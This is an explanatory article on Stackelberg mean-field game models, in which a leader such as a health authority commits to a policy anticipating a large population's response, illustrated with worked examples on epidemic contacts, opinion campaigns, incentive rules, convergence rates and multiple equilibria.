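# Stackelberg and mean-field game models of a leader steering a large population, and their use in social governance

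## What is a leader-follower game with a very large population?

A leader-follower game with a very large population is a mathematical model of one powerful decision-maker and many followers who each have little influence. The leader, which may be a government, regulator, platform or advertiser, commits to a policy first, anticipating how the followers will respond. The followers then adjust to the policy and to one another until none of them can gain by changing course alone. Researchers call this a Stackelberg mean-field game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described markets with a leader in 1934, and the theory of mean-field games, which mathematicians and engineers developed in the 2000s for games with too many players to track individually.

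A health authority may want to reduce social contacts in a city of a million people during an epidemic. It can close venues, fine gatherings or publish advice, but it cannot control how many people each resident meets. Residents value company and fear infection, and their risk of infection depends on how much everyone else goes out. Any measure therefore works partly through residents' reactions to one another, and those reactions can undo some of its effect.

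### Best responses and the advantage of moving first

Game theory describes each player by their available choices and a cost they want to minimize. A player's best response is the choice with the lowest cost, given what everyone else does. In a Nash equilibrium, every player makes a best response, so no one can lower their own cost by changing only their own choice.

A small example with invented numbers shows what this involves. Let a be a resident's daily contacts and m the city-wide average, and suppose that each resident bears the cost

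½(a − 12)² + ½am.

The first term is the discomfort of departing from the 12 contacts a resident would choose without the disease. The second is the risk of infection, which grows with the resident's own contacts and with everybody else's. Minimising over a gives the best response a = 12 − m/2. If residents expect an average of 12, each chooses 6, and if they expect 6, each chooses 9, so both expectations turn out wrong. The expectation is correct only when it is 8, because each resident then chooses 8, and this is the Nash equilibrium.

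In this equilibrium, each resident has a cost of 40, whereas each would have a cost of 36 if everyone had 6 contacts. No resident can bring this about alone, because when the city averages 6 contacts, a single resident can lower their own cost further by having 9. If residents could agree on one behaviour to minimise their common cost, they would choose 6 contacts. Finding such a behaviour is a mean-field control problem. The difference in cost between the two outcomes gives the authority a reason to intervene.

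Suppose the authority attaches a penalty t to every contact, in the same units of cost. The best response becomes a = 12 − t − m/2. A penalty of 2 lowers average contacts from 8 to about 6.7. An authority that treated the average as fixed at 8 would predict a fall to 6, because it would overlook that residents go out a little more when fewer contacts make the city safer. Lowering the average to 6 requires a penalty of 3.

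The reasoning that arrives at 3 is von Stackelberg's idea. *Nonlinear Open-Loop Mean field Stackelberg Stochastic Differential Game* (Huang and Huang, 2025) sets it out for two players. One first works out the follower's best response to each decision the leader might announce, which gives the response as a function of the leader's decision. The leader knows this function and uses it to pick the decision that serves the leader best.

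The order of moves matters as well as the foresight. Suppose the penalty costs money to enforce, and the authority and the residents decide at the same moment. The authority must then take the residents' choices as given, so its best response is to impose no penalty, and the average stays at 8. An authority that announces the penalty first, and is bound by it, can reach an outcome that simultaneous play rules out. Commitment is therefore demanding in practice, because an authority that can drop the penalty once people have stayed at home is not a leader in von Stackelberg's sense.

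### One representative player in place of a million

The example can be solved by hand because nothing in it changes over time. In a real epidemic people fall ill and recover, and a resident's best plan for the coming weeks could depend on the condition of every other resident. If each of a million people is susceptible, infected or recovered, the city has 3 to the power of 1,000,000 possible configurations, a number with about 477,000 digits. Bensoussan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On Convergence Rates of General N-Player Stackelberg Games*, explain that this "curse of dimensionality" makes exact Nash equilibria impractical to find when there are many players. The standard approach also requires every player to know the states and characteristics of all the others, as Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006) observed in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, and no resident of a city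 has that information.

The problem can be simplified because a resident needs to know only how many others are infected, not which ones, and because one person in a million hardly affects that number. A resident who adds a contact raises the city's average by a millionth of a contact. Huang and colleagues and, independently, the mathematicians Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions each developed a theory from these facts. Lasry and Lions coined the term "mean field games". Both groups drew on statistical physics, which models the combined effect of a great many particles instead of the separate pull of each one. The mean field is the distribution of states or actions across the whole population, or a summary of it such as the average. *Mean field games*, a survey of the approach by Lasry and Lions (2007), describes very large numbers of "rational players" who have little information about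 the game and choose their strategies based on the aggregate information that everyone's actions generate. Games with infinitely many players had been studied before, but Huang and colleagues noted that most of the earlier work had used static models.

With the crowd reduced to a distribution, the modeller can study one representative player who faces it. Laurière (2025), in *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games*, gives the standard form. The player's state at time t is X, the player's behaviour (the "control") is α, and the distribution of states in the population is μ. The state changes according to

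dX = b(X, α, μ) dt + σ dW,

where b is the drift, the systematic part of the change, and σ dW is random disturbance particular to that player. The player chooses α to minimise an expected cost J(α, μ), which adds up running costs over the period and a final cost at the end. A mean-field equilibrium is a pair, a behaviour α̂ and a distribution μ̂, that meets two conditions.

Optimality: J(α̂, μ̂) ≤ J(α, μ̂) for every alternative behaviour α. Given the distribution, the representative player can do no better.

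Consistency means that μ̂ is, at every moment, the distribution of X that results when the player uses α̂. If the whole population uses α̂, it produces the same distribution that each member was responding to.

In the contacts example, a = 12 − m/2 expresses optimality and a = m expresses consistency. When the game runs over time, each condition becomes a differential equation. How cautious a resident should be today depends on how the epidemic will develop, so one computes the best plan backwards from the end of the period, using a Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. A Fokker–Planck equation describes how the epidemic develops forwards from today's infections. Each equation depends on the other's solution, so one has to solve them together. This is hard, but the difficulty no longer grows with the number of residents.

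The solution is an exact equilibrium for an infinite population but only an approximate one for a finite population. Under suitable conditions, if all N players adopt α̂, none can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating, and ε shrinks to zero as N grows.

It also rests on two assumptions that Laurière calls homogeneity and anonymity. Homogeneity means that all players have the same dynamics and the same cost function. One resident can be ill and another well, but two residents in the same state face the same problem. Anonymity means that players affect one another only through the distribution, not as particular individuals. Neither assumption fits a city well. Residents are not homogeneous, since a nurse cannot cut contacts as an accountant can, and an eighty-year-old has more to fear from infection than a student. Nor are their interactions anonymous, since people catch infections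 from their own families and colleagues.

Modellers can relax the assumptions and still use the method. The 2006 model of Huang and colleagues already allowed for several classes of player, each with its own dynamics. In more recent "graphon" games, which Laurière also surveys, the strength of the influence between two players can depend on who they are. Adding a health authority to the game is a larger departure because it breaks both homogeneity and anonymity. The authority differs from every resident in its aims and powers, and every resident responds to it in particular.

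### How the leader entered the models

In an ordinary mean-field game, no single player influences the population as a whole. Firoozi (2020), in *LQG Mean Field Games with a Major Agent*, traces the first model with one influential player and a large population of small ones to a 2010 paper by Minyi Huang. That model was linear-quadratic, meaning it had linear dynamics and quadratic costs, which keeps the equations tractable. Models with this mix of players are called major-minor games, and all players in them, including the influential one, choose simultaneously.

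The major player in such a game can still influence the crowd. In *Mean Field LQG Games with Mass Behavior Responsive to A Major Player*, Nguyen and Huang let the major player's state enter the minor players' dynamics, so its control shifts the mean field. But the solution remains a Nash equilibrium. The major and minor players respond to each other's strategies, and the major player cannot announce a policy first and let the others adjust to it.

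The words "leader" and "follower" appeared soon afterwards, in a different sense, in *Mean Field LQG Control in Leader-Follower Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (Nourian, Caines and colleagues, 2012). In this model, a large group of leaders balance approaching a reference path that only they know against keeping close to their own average. The followers track a mixture of their own average and the leaders', and infer the path from noisy observations of some of the leaders. Huang and Huang count this among the models that combine Stackelberg games with mean-field games, which is a loose classification because the leaders ignore the followers instead of anticipating their reactions, and Nourian and colleagues prove an approximate Nash equilibrium. The model suits a flock or a convoy in which some members know the route, but not a health authority that needs to anticipate how residents will react.

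In two papers published in 2015 and 2016, Alain Bensoussan, Michael Chau and Phillip Yam added what was missing, a leader who anticipates how the population will respond. *Mean Field Games with a Dominating Player*, which circulated in 2014 but was the later of the two to be published, objected that existing models treated the mean field as something outside the major player's control problem. In their model, the representative follower first solves an individual problem, and the consistency condition then fixes the mean field. The dominating player optimises knowing that a change of policy will change that mean field, or even "essentially determine" it. They thought this natural for "actual" governance, where the governor often sets the rules and citizens follow them. Their objection applies less to Nguyen and Huang, whose mean field does respond to the major player, so the order in which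 the players choose separates the models more reliably.

The other paper, *Mean Field Stackelberg Games* (Bensoussan, Chau and Yam, 2015), adds a delay before each follower learns what the leader has done. Each follower knows their own delay, but the leader and the other followers know only how delays are distributed. In the city, some residents would hear of a closure within the hour and others days later, and the authority would have to plan without knowing how long the news would take to reach each resident.

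Both papers left a gap on the leader's side, which matters most to a government. Huang and Huang report that Bensoussan, Chau and Yam proved that the followers' strategies form an approximate equilibrium, but not that the leader's policy, computed for an infinite population, is close to the best policy for a finite one. Jun Moon and Tamer Başar proved a result covering both the leader and the followers for a linear-quadratic model. Huang and Huang extended it to a class of nonlinear models in 2025, and later that year Bensoussan, Huang and colleagues calculated how fast the error shrinks as the population grows.

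The main reason to give the influential player the first move is realism. Bensoussan and colleagues argue that simultaneous choice limits the usefulness of major-minor games in economics and finance, because most governors, though not all-powerful, have some authority to steer the community they govern. That seems right for a health authority with legal powers, but less obviously so for one that can only advise, or one that changes its rules every week in response to the latest figures and so reacts to the population as much as it leads it.

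The followers don't have to be selfish, either. In *Leader-Follower Mean Field LQG Games with Multiplicative Noise* (Wang, Zhang and Zhang, 2025), the leader announces a strategy and the followers then cooperate to minimise the sum of their costs. The paper's example is macroeconomic regulation, where the government leads and local authorities follow. Once the leader has moved, the followers face a mean-field control problem, as residents would if they could agree on 6 contacts each. The leader's best strategy depends on whether local authorities in a particular state cooperate this smoothly.

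### What "social governance" means

"Social governance" is mainly a policy term. It translates the Chinese *shehui zhili*, which the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted in its November 2013 decision on deepening reform to replace the older "social management" (*shehui guanli*). In this usage, it means that public authorities order collective life together with the organisations and people they govern. The decision kept the Party in the lead and gave the government the guiding role, but it also called for social organisations to take part and for residents to manage some of their own affairs. It included in social governance the prevention and settlement of social conflicts, and public safety in a wide sense, from food and medicines to disasters and policing.

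Leader-follower models fit only part of social governance. They need a leader with a definite instrument, such as a rule, a tax, a price or a message, and a population whose response the modeller can express in numbers. Suitable tasks include shifting opinions, slowing epidemics, setting taxes and steering the production and use of energy. Laurière lists applications to advertising, epidemic control, carbon taxes, electricity demand and markets in renewable energy certificates. Mediation of disputes and self-government by residents have no obvious counterpart in the equations, where followers respond to the leader's aims but do not help set them.

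The followers in all the models described so far look ahead and choose actions to minimise their costs. In a second family of models, from the study of crowds and opinion dynamics, individuals follow fixed interaction rules, such as moving a little towards the average behaviour of the people they meet. A controller sets the behaviour of a few individuals in the hope that the rest will gradually follow. The two families can give different predictions. If a city authority announces that venues will close next week, residents who optimise may change their plans today, perhaps by going out while they still can, whereas residents who merely copy their neighbours will carry on as before until the neighbours change.

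## How does the leader choose a policy when the whole population will react?

The leader works out how the population would respond to each policy, then chooses with those responses in mind, as the health authority did when it set the penalty on contacts. A small example about opinions, which can be solved by hand, shows why the outcome depends heavily on whether people believe the leader will keep its word.

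### A campaign to move an average opinion

Suppose that opinions about a vaccine lie on a line and average 0, and that a health authority would like the average to be 1. Resident i has a private leaning s_i, and the leanings average 0. The authority publishes a message u, which is also a point on the line, and each resident then adopts the opinion x_i that minimises

(x_i − s_i)² + λ(x_i − m)² + κ(x_i − u)²,

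where m is the average opinion. The first term is the discomfort of giving up one's own leaning, the second the discomfort of standing apart from other people, and the third the discomfort of contradicting the authority. The numbers λ and κ set the weight of conformity and of the message relative to the private leaning.

Each resident treats m as fixed, so setting the derivative to zero gives the best response

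x_i = (s_i + λm + κu) / (1 + λ + κ),

which is a weighted average of the resident's leaning, the average opinion and the message. Averaging this over all residents makes the leanings cancel and leaves an equation in m alone, whose solution is

m = κu / (1 + κ).

Each message therefore leads to exactly one mean-field equilibrium. Conformity does not affect the average, but it reduces the spread, because x_i − m = s_i / (1 + λ + κ). With κ = 0.25, two residents whose leanings are 1 and −1 end up 1.6 apart if λ is 0 and about 0.9 apart if λ is 1.

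Conformity slows each resident down but does not reduce how far the average finally moves. With λ = 1 and a message of 2.5, residents who expect the average to stay at 0 move by only 0.28 on average. If they expect an average of 0.28, they move to 0.40, and if they expect 0.40, they move to 0.46, because conformity pulls them toward the average they expect. The only expectation that proves correct is 0.5, which is also the average they would reach without conformity.

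With κ = 0.25, the average opinion m is one fifth of the message u. Suppose the authority's cost is (m − 1)² + 0.04u², where the second term represents the money and credibility that a strong message uses up. Substituting m = 0.2u gives (0.2u − 1)² + 0.04u², which is lowest at u = 2.5. This message is two and a half times the target opinion of 1, but it brings the average only to 0.5. The authority's cost is then 0.5, compared with 1 for doing nothing. Reaching the target would take a message of 5 and cost 1, the same as doing nothing.

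The campaign also imposes a cost on residents. A resident with a leaning of 0 bears a cost of 1.25 under the campaign and none without it, because messages in this model work by making dissent uncomfortable rather than by giving people new information. An authority that cared only about the residents' average cost would choose u = 0. The definition of a leader allows this objective but does not require it. *Master Equation for Discrete-Time Stackelberg Mean Field Games with single leader* (2022) includes, as a special case, a leader whose reward is the sum of the followers' expected rewards.

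### What commitment is worth

As with the penalty on contacts, an authority that chose at the same time as the residents would have to take m as given. Its message u would then affect its cost only through the term 0.04u², so it would choose u = 0. Residents would expect this, the average would stay at 0, and the authority's cost would be 1. In this example, the authority lowers its cost from 1 to 0.5 entirely by speaking first and being bound by what it has said.

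Staying bound to the policy is hard. Once residents have settled around 0.5, the authority no longer needs the message and would like to drop it to 0, which would cut its cost from 0.5 to 0.25. Residents would not object, since the cost to someone with a leaning of 0 would fall from 1.25 to about 0.31. Game theorists call a policy time inconsistent when, as here, it is the best plan at the outset but no longer the best once people have acted on it.

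Residents who foresee the change of course will not move. They expect a message of 0, so they have no reason to adjust to one of 2.5. The average stays at 0 and the authority's cost returns to 1. An authority that everyone expects to reconsider therefore gains nothing by announcing first. Good intentions don't help, because breaking the promise is better for both sides at the moment it is broken. The authority needs something outside the model to bind it to its promise, such as a statute that is slow to repeal or a campaign it has paid for in advance.

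### The general model and its two steps

In most applications the leader and the followers act over a period of time, and chance plays a part. Laurière gives each of them a state. The leader's state X⁰ might be the health service's spare capacity, and its policy is α⁰. With the notation used earlier for a follower's state X, behaviour α and population distribution μ, the states change according to

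dX⁰ = b⁰(X⁰, α⁰, μ) dt + σ⁰ dW⁰,

dX = b(X, α, μ, X⁰, α⁰) dt + σ dW.

The leader's state and policy can affect every follower directly, but the population affects the leader only through the distribution of followers' states. Each follower has a private disturbance W, and these disturbances average out over a large population. The leader's disturbance W⁰ does not average out because it reaches everybody, so the mean field μ is random. It is the distribution of followers' states given the leader's shocks so far.

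If one follower uses α while all the others use α′ and the leader uses α⁰, that follower's expected cost is J(α, α′, α⁰). The leader's expected cost is J⁰(α⁰, α′). Laurière writes both costs as functions of behaviour rather than of the mean field, because a change in the leader's policy can shift the mean field even if followers keep the same rule.

For a given policy α⁰, let E(α⁰) be the set of mean-field equilibria among the followers, which contains every behaviour α̂ such that

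J(α̂, α̂, α⁰) ≤ J(α, α̂, α⁰) for every α.

A Stackelberg mean-field equilibrium is a policy α* together with a behaviour α̂ in E(α*) such that

J⁰(α*, α̂) ≤ J⁰(α⁰, α̃) for every policy α⁰ and every α̃ in E(α⁰).

If a policy can lead to several equilibria, this definition assumes the leader expects the one it likes best. Whether the answer can be trusted depends a good deal on that assumption.

In a major-minor game, the influential player takes the followers' behaviour as given, so its condition is J⁰(α*, α̂) ≤ J⁰(α⁰, α̂), with the same α̂ on both sides. The difference from a Stackelberg game is often smaller than in the opinion example, where a player who moves simultaneously with the followers has no power at all. In Nguyen and Huang's model, the major player can still influence the followers through its own state.

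As in the examples, the modeller looks for such an equilibrium by solving the followers' problem first and then the leader's. Cong, Shi and Wang (2024), in *Linear-Quadratic Stackelberg Mean Field Games and Teams with Arbitrary Population Sizes*, describe these steps as the two phases of a Stackelberg game. *Stackelberg games with the third party* (2024) applies the procedure to a large firm that announces its output to many small ones. The small firms affect one another only through their average, so each faces a separate control problem once the announcement and the average are fixed. The large firm then optimises subject to the average that those solutions generate.

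Two approaches to the first step are common. The fixed-point approach applies the optimality and consistency conditions directly to an infinite population. The direct approach solves the game for a finite number of followers, then lets that number grow to infinity. Taking the limit before or after the optimisation may give different results. *Multiscale Control of Stackelberg Games* (2020) derives conditions under which the results agree for a linear-quadratic game.

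The second step is usually harder. In an ordinary control problem, the state starts from a known value and the controller pushes it forwards. Here, the state also depends partly on future policy, because what followers do today depends on the policies they expect next month.

### The equations when everything is linear or quadratic

A linear-quadratic version of the opinion campaign shows what this means in practice. Let the campaign run from time 0 to time T, and let residents change their minds gradually. To keep the equations short, give every resident a leaning of 0 and let random events keep their opinions apart. A resident's opinion follows dx = a dt + σ dW, where a is the speed at which the resident deliberately changes it, and the resident minimises the expected total over the campaign of

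½[a² + x² + λ(x − m)² + κ(x − u)²].

The new term, a², is the effort of changing one's mind, and the rest is as before. This is a simple case of Laurière's linear-quadratic example, with a leader's message added. The best response has the form a = −(px + r), where p and r change over time but are the same for all residents. Three equations relate p, r and the average opinion m.

The Riccati equation: −dp/dt = 1 + λ + κ − p², with p(T) = 0.

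The forward equation: dm/dt = −(pm + r), with m(0) = 0.

The backward equation: dr/dt = pr + λm + κu, with r(T) = 0.

The solution p of the Riccati equation determines how strongly residents correct an opinion that makes them uncomfortable. The equation doesn't include the average or the message, so one can solve it first, working backwards from time T. At T, p is 0 because changing one's mind at the last moment takes effort and brings no relief. With λ = 1 and κ = 0.25, p stays close to 1.5 for most of a long campaign and drops to 0 as the end approaches.

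The quantity r determines where residents are heading. Their behaviour amounts to moving towards the point −r/p at a rate p. The backward equation computes that point from all future average opinions and messages, giving more weight to the nearer ones. The forward equation then calculates how the average opinion changes from its present value, given that the average resident behaves like everyone else.

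As in other mean-field games, one has to solve the forward and backward equations together, and Laurière calls this coupling the key difficulty of the theory. The solution is the mean-field equilibrium for a given path of messages. If the message stays constant for long enough, opinions stop changing and the equations give the one-shot result m = κu/(1 + κ).

That completes the first step. In the second, the authority minimises the total over the campaign of (m − 1)² + 0.04u², and both the forward and the backward equation constrain it. Each constraint brings in one new variable. The variable y measures how much the authority would gain from a slightly higher average, and ψ measures how much it gains from pulling residents' plans towards its goal. They satisfy

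dy/dt = py − 2(1 − m) − λψ, with y(T) = 0,

dψ/dt = y − pψ, with ψ(0) = 0,

and the best message is u = κψ/0.08.

The condition ψ(0) = 0 makes the opening message 0. Residents shift their opinions in advance of a message they know is coming, so a message late in the campaign influences everything they do before it, while one at the very start has no earlier behavior to influence. In a long campaign, the best message climbs from 0 to about 2.2 after one unit of time, then stays near 2.5, the one-shot answer, until the closing stretch. One can think of ψ as a record of promises on which people have already acted. If the authority solved its problem again halfway through, it would face the same temptation as in the one-shot example, because the new solution would start with ψ = 0 and the current message would fall from 2.5 to 0.

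Larger models have the same structure with more equations. In *Linear Quadratic Mean Field Stackelberg Games* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the leader has its own state, and its optimal plan comes from a system of eight coupled equations. Four run forwards and four backwards, and two of the forward ones start at 0 for the reason just given. The paper assumes that this system has a solution, and shows that it does if a further Riccati equation has a solution over the whole period. That condition may fail, because the solution of a Riccati equation can grow without limit before the period ends.

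Without the linear-quadratic structure, a follower's behaviour may not reduce to a few coefficients such as p and r. Huang and Huang report that working out the followers' average is much more complicated in their nonlinear model than in earlier linear-quadratic ones, and modellers often have to use numerical methods.

### A plan fixed in advance or a rule that reads the situation

The campaign just described is an open-loop policy because the authority announces the whole course of its messages at the start. If chance affects the leader, an open-loop policy may also specify a response to each possible shock. A feedback policy is a rule for choosing an action based on the current situation, such as a subsidy that rises when vaccination falls.

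Huang and Yang (2023), in *Linear-quadratic mean field Stackelberg games*, distinguish two ways for a leader to choose a rule. In the closed-loop solution, the leader chooses the rule for the entire period at once, allowing for the followers' reaction, and commits to it. In the feedback solution, the leader works back from the end of the period by dynamic programming, doing the best it can at each moment given what it will do later. The feedback solution is time consistent. Huang and Yang (2020), in *Mean Field Stackelberg Games: State Feedback Equilibrium*, had proved this for a linear-quadratic model by showing that a leader who stops halfway and solves the remaining game gets the same Riccati equations, and therefore the same rule. They point out that the solutions of Bensoussan, Chau and Yam, and of Moon and Başar, are generally not time consistent.

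Under the feedback rules, the leader's action is a weighted sum of its own state and the followers' average state. A follower's action is a weighted sum of those two quantities and the follower's own state. The weights come from a pair of Riccati equations, and Huang and Yang show that a solution of this quadratic type exists exactly when that pair can be solved. No player needs to know the full distribution of states. In a finite population, the players don't even need to measure the average, because they can use a forecast computed from the leader's state, whose error shrinks as the population grows. But if the model is wrong and the population departs from the forecast, rules that use the forecast will not correct for the difference.

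Huang and Yang show that the followers' behaviour is a true mean-field equilibrium against the leader's time-consistent rule, but that the leader could generally do strictly better by committing to a different rule for the whole period. This makes it hard to say in what sense the feedback solution is optimal. Huang and Yang adapt a device that Ivar Ekeland and Ali Lazrak introduced for other time-inconsistent problems, and treat each player as a succession of decision-makers who each have control only for an instant. They then prove that, in a finite population, the possible gain from changing course over such an instant becomes negligible as the number of followers grows. This guarantee applies to a government deciding what to do today, but not to one comparing ten-year plans.

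In the opinion campaign, an authority that cannot commit to future messages loses all its influence. A message sent now does not change what residents are doing now, and residents know that the authority will face the same calculation at every later moment, so the time-consistent policy is to send a message of 0 throughout. Huang and Yang's leader keeps some influence because its action can enter the followers' dynamics and costs directly. For example, a road closure changes how people travel that day, whether or not they expect it to last. A lack of commitment should therefore do less damage to policies that act immediately than to policies that work through expectations.

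Wang, Xu and colleagues compared the two kinds of solution in a simulation with one leader and 20 followers. The leader wanted its own state to match some multiple of the followers' average, and the simulation varied that multiple from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.001, averaging 200 runs at each step. The leader did better under the open-loop policy, while the followers generally did better under the feedback policy. This fits the opinion example, where commitment helps the authority and hurts the residents. But commitment helped residents in the contacts example, where a penalty of 3 brought them to the outcome they would have agreed on among themselves, and worked only because the authority was bound by it. The simulation also used a single set of values for all the other parameters, and Wang, Zhang and Zhang still describe the relationship among the different solutions as unclear. This evidence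 is not enough to conclude that people are usually better off under a government that cannot bind itself.

### Followers who act as a team

If the followers cooperate, the first step becomes a mean-field control problem, and the second stays the same. The effect of cooperation depends on the model. In the contacts example, cooperating residents need no penalty. An authority that mistook them for self-interested residents and set the penalty at 3 would push them down to 4.5 contacts each, which is far too few. In the one-shot opinion example, cooperation changes nothing. A resident who shifts the average moves it closer to some people and further from others, and the effects on everyone else cancel because deviations from an average sum to zero.

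Cong and colleagues define and solve both cases. They also derive strategies that are exact for any number of followers, whereas most other results rely on strategies computed from the infinite model, which are only approximate for finite populations. In the cooperative model of Wang, Xu and colleagues, the error with N followers is at most of the order of 1/√N for both the open-loop and the feedback solution, so four times as many followers halve the bound. Cong and colleagues object that such approximate strategies can be seriously wrong when the number of followers is not large.

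Cong and colleagues' strategies are exactly optimal only among those in which each player uses nothing but their own starting point and the random shocks to their own state. A follower who could also observe the others might do better. The usual approximate results show only that each strategy is nearly the best, but they compare it with alternatives that may draw on information about everyone. The exact solution seems the safer choice for a province with a dozen local authorities, provided the authorities really do know so little about one another. For a city of a million, the approximation error is likely to be small compared with the errors in the model itself.

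### Rewards that depend on what followers do

In all these policies, the leader responds to the situation but not to what followers have just chosen. A tax authority, by contrast, announces a schedule, people decide how much to earn and report, and their tax bills depend on those decisions. Such a policy, called an incentive rule, can be much more powerful than a fixed message.

Sanjari, Bose and Başar (2025), in *Incentive designs for Stackelberg games with a large number of followers*, construct incentive rules by working in the opposite direction from the two-step procedure. They begin with the outcome that the leader would choose if everyone obeyed. They then look for a rule under which followers, each pursuing their own interest, bring about that outcome. One crude answer is a threat to punish any departure severely, which they consider unsuitable for policy-makers. They want a penalty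 that grows smoothly with the size of the departure, and their rule has the form

leader's action = planned action + Q × (followers' actions − desired actions),

where Q sets the strength of the response. If everyone complies, the second part is zero and the leader simply carries out its plan.

For a finite number of followers, such a rule provably exists and gives the leader the same result as full obedience. The main conditions are that costs are convex, followers are interchangeable from the leader's point of view, and the leader's action affects each follower's cost. In general the leader must also observe every follower's action, although in some cases the average action is enough.

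The opinion example shows both the strength of the method and its weakness. Let all N residents have a leaning of 0, and let the authority announce that its message will be

u = 5N(m − 1).

If everyone holds the opinion 1, the message is 0 and the authority reaches its goal at a cost of 0, compared with 0.5 for the best fixed message. No resident gains by deviating. Someone who shifts to 0.9 lowers the average by 0.1/N, which changes the message to −0.5. The discomfort of being so far from the message then outweighs the comfort of being closer to their own leaning.

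The factor N is a problem because one person hardly moves the average, so the authority has to react enormously to tiny changes in it for that person to feel any consequence. In a city of a million, the message would change by 5 million for each unit of change in the average, so a survey error of 0.001 in the average would shift the message by 5,000. In an example with quadratic costs and normally distributed information, Sanjari and colleagues prove that no sequence of smooth incentive rules based on the average action converges to a limit of finite strength as the number of followers grows. They expect the same of abrupt threats, though their proof does not cover them. The result for finite populations is excellent but has no infinite-population limit, which is an important exception to the usual pattern, where the infinite population is the easier case and a good guide to large finite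 ones.

Sanjari and colleagues suggest that the leader focus on one major follower, whose actions the rest take into account, instead of trying to reward everyone. A government might make an agreement with a dominant employer and leave smaller firms to adjust. In a quadratic example with such a follower, the incentive rule does have a well-defined limit. But the leader loses some power, since influencing one follower generally achieves less than influencing all of them.

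The impossibility result applies to a leader with a single action that everyone shares, so another way to avoid it is to respond to each follower separately. *Robust Incentive Stackelberg Mean Field Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Game with Model Uncertainty* (2025) gives the leader a separate action for each follower, made up of a planned part and a correction for that follower's own departure from the desired behaviour. One person's departure then changes that person's treatment directly, as with a tax bill, rather than through the average. However, the leader needs to know what each person did. According to the paper, a leader facing a very large population would probably respond to its aggregate behaviour instead and use broad instruments such as benchmark interest rates, taxes and subsidies.

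A related model comes from contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how to pay people whose effort can't be fully controlled. The leader promises each follower a payment at the end that depends on the path of that follower's state. Laurière describes a class of these models in which the leader's payment enters the followers' final cost, so the game between leader and followers reduces to a mean-field control problem.

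## When can the leader trust the model's answer?

A leader can solve its model correctly and still choose a bad policy. The solution is for an infinite population, but real populations are finite. It usually depends on the followers settling into one particular equilibrium, although there may be others. It also treats the followers' costs as known, when the modeller has only estimated them.

### How many followers make a large population?

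With N followers, the infinite-population solution is only approximately optimal. Bensoussan and colleagues prove that, as N grows, the most a follower could gain by deviating and the most the leader could gain from another policy shrink at the same rate. The rate depends on n, the number of quantities that describe one follower's state, and on how news of the leader reaches the followers. As in the 2015 model of Bensoussan, Chau and Yam, followers receive this news after private delays, which they may have reason to conceal.

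The table applies these rates to a million followers, leaving out the constants that multiply them.

| Assumptions | Rate | Error with a million followers | Population growth needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The population affects how states change only through averages, added separately from everything else; any n | 1/√N | 0.001 | 4 times |
| Delays take a limited number of fixed values; n below 4 | N^(−1/4) | 0.03 | 16 times |
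| Delays take any value in a range, and the leader's policy does not affect the size of its own random shocks; n below 4 | N^(−1/6) | 0.1 | 64 times |
| The same, with n = 10 | N^(−2/(3n)) | 0.4 | about 33,000 times |

At best, the error falls at the same rate as in an opinion poll, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of people. An average over a million people has a sampling error of about a thousandth of the spread between them, however complicated each person's state is. Linear-quadratic models such as the opinion campaign also reach this rate.

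The other rates are slower because followers may respond to the whole distribution of states, which a finite population approximates less accurately than an average. The error grows quickly with the number of dimensions. If ten numbers describe each resident, a million residents can fill a grid with only four points along each dimension, because 4 to the power of 10 is roughly a million.

Delays slow convergence further. To handle delays that can take any value, Bensoussan and colleagues sort the followers into groups with nearly equal delays. Using more groups reduces the error from differing delays within each group but increases the error from having fewer followers in each. The best balance between these errors gives an exponent of 1/6 instead of 1/4. If the leader's policy also changes the size of its own random shocks, the exponent for n below 4 lies between 1/8 and 1/6, depending on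 how rare extreme starting states are. With a million followers, the error is then between 0.18 and 0.1.

These figures compare rates and do not predict the size of the error. The rates leave out constants that depend on the length of the period and on how sharply the players' states and costs respond to one another, and Bensoussan and colleagues do not calculate them. The rates are also upper bounds, so the true error may be smaller. But the proof requires the delays to be independent of one another and of people's circumstances. In a city, neighbours tend to hear news together, and people without a phone tend to hear it late. If whole districts react at once, a million residents may average out no better than a few hundred independent ones.

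The theorem has another condition that matters more for policy. Bensoussan and colleagues assume that the infinite-population problem has a solution and that the followers have a single equilibrium response to each of the leader's policies, leaving the proof to a separate paper. Without that condition, a small ε still means nobody gains much by leaving the computed equilibrium, but the population may not reach it.

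### Paying for certainty when there are several equilibria

Suppose residents choose between two payment apps, A and B, each of which is more useful the more people use it. If a share p of residents uses A, a user of A gets a benefit of cp and a user of B gets c(1 − p) + a. Here c measures how much people gain from matching others, and a is a subsidy the government pays each user of B, the app it prefers.

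Let c be 1 and the subsidy zero. If everyone uses A, a user gets 1, and anyone who switched alone would get 0, so nobody switches. The same is true if everyone uses B. An even split is also an equilibrium, but an unstable one, because a few extra users on either side make that side more attractive to everyone.

Everyone using B is an equilibrium even without a subsidy, so an optimistic leader expects that outcome and pays nothing. A pessimistic leader must rule out the equilibrium in which everyone uses A. When everyone uses A, a resident who switches gets only the subsidy, so the subsidy must exceed 1. A subsidy of exactly 1 leaves residents indifferent, and in the worst case they all stay with A. Any subsidy above 1 works, so the pessimistic leader can bring the cost as close to 1 per user as desired but has no exact best policy.

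The Stackelberg mean-field equilibrium defined earlier is optimistic because it uses the leader's lowest cost among the followers' equilibria. Laurière notes that the pessimistic version uses the highest cost instead. The leader then chooses α⁰ to minimise the largest value of J⁰(α⁰, α̃) over all α̃ in E(α⁰).

Optimism is a reasonable convention in games with one follower, which may explain why it became standard. Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, point out that a single follower with several best responses is equally well off with each of them, so it loses nothing by choosing the one the leader prefers. A group of followers need not be indifferent between its equilibria. Another equilibrium may be better for some followers than the leader's favourite and worse for none. Even if all the followers would prefer the leader's favourite, they may remain in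 a different equilibrium because no follower can move the group alone.

Most leaders know something about the population's current behaviour, and Li and colleagues suggest that a leader who can predict which equilibrium the followers will select should plan for that one. In the app example, B is better for a resident when a exceeds c(2p − 1). If residents judge by present shares and 70% use A, a subsidy just over 0.4 is enough to start them switching to B, and each switch makes B more attractive to the rest. This subsidy is much smaller than the one a pessimistic leader would pay, but to rely on it the leader has to know how residents form their expectations.

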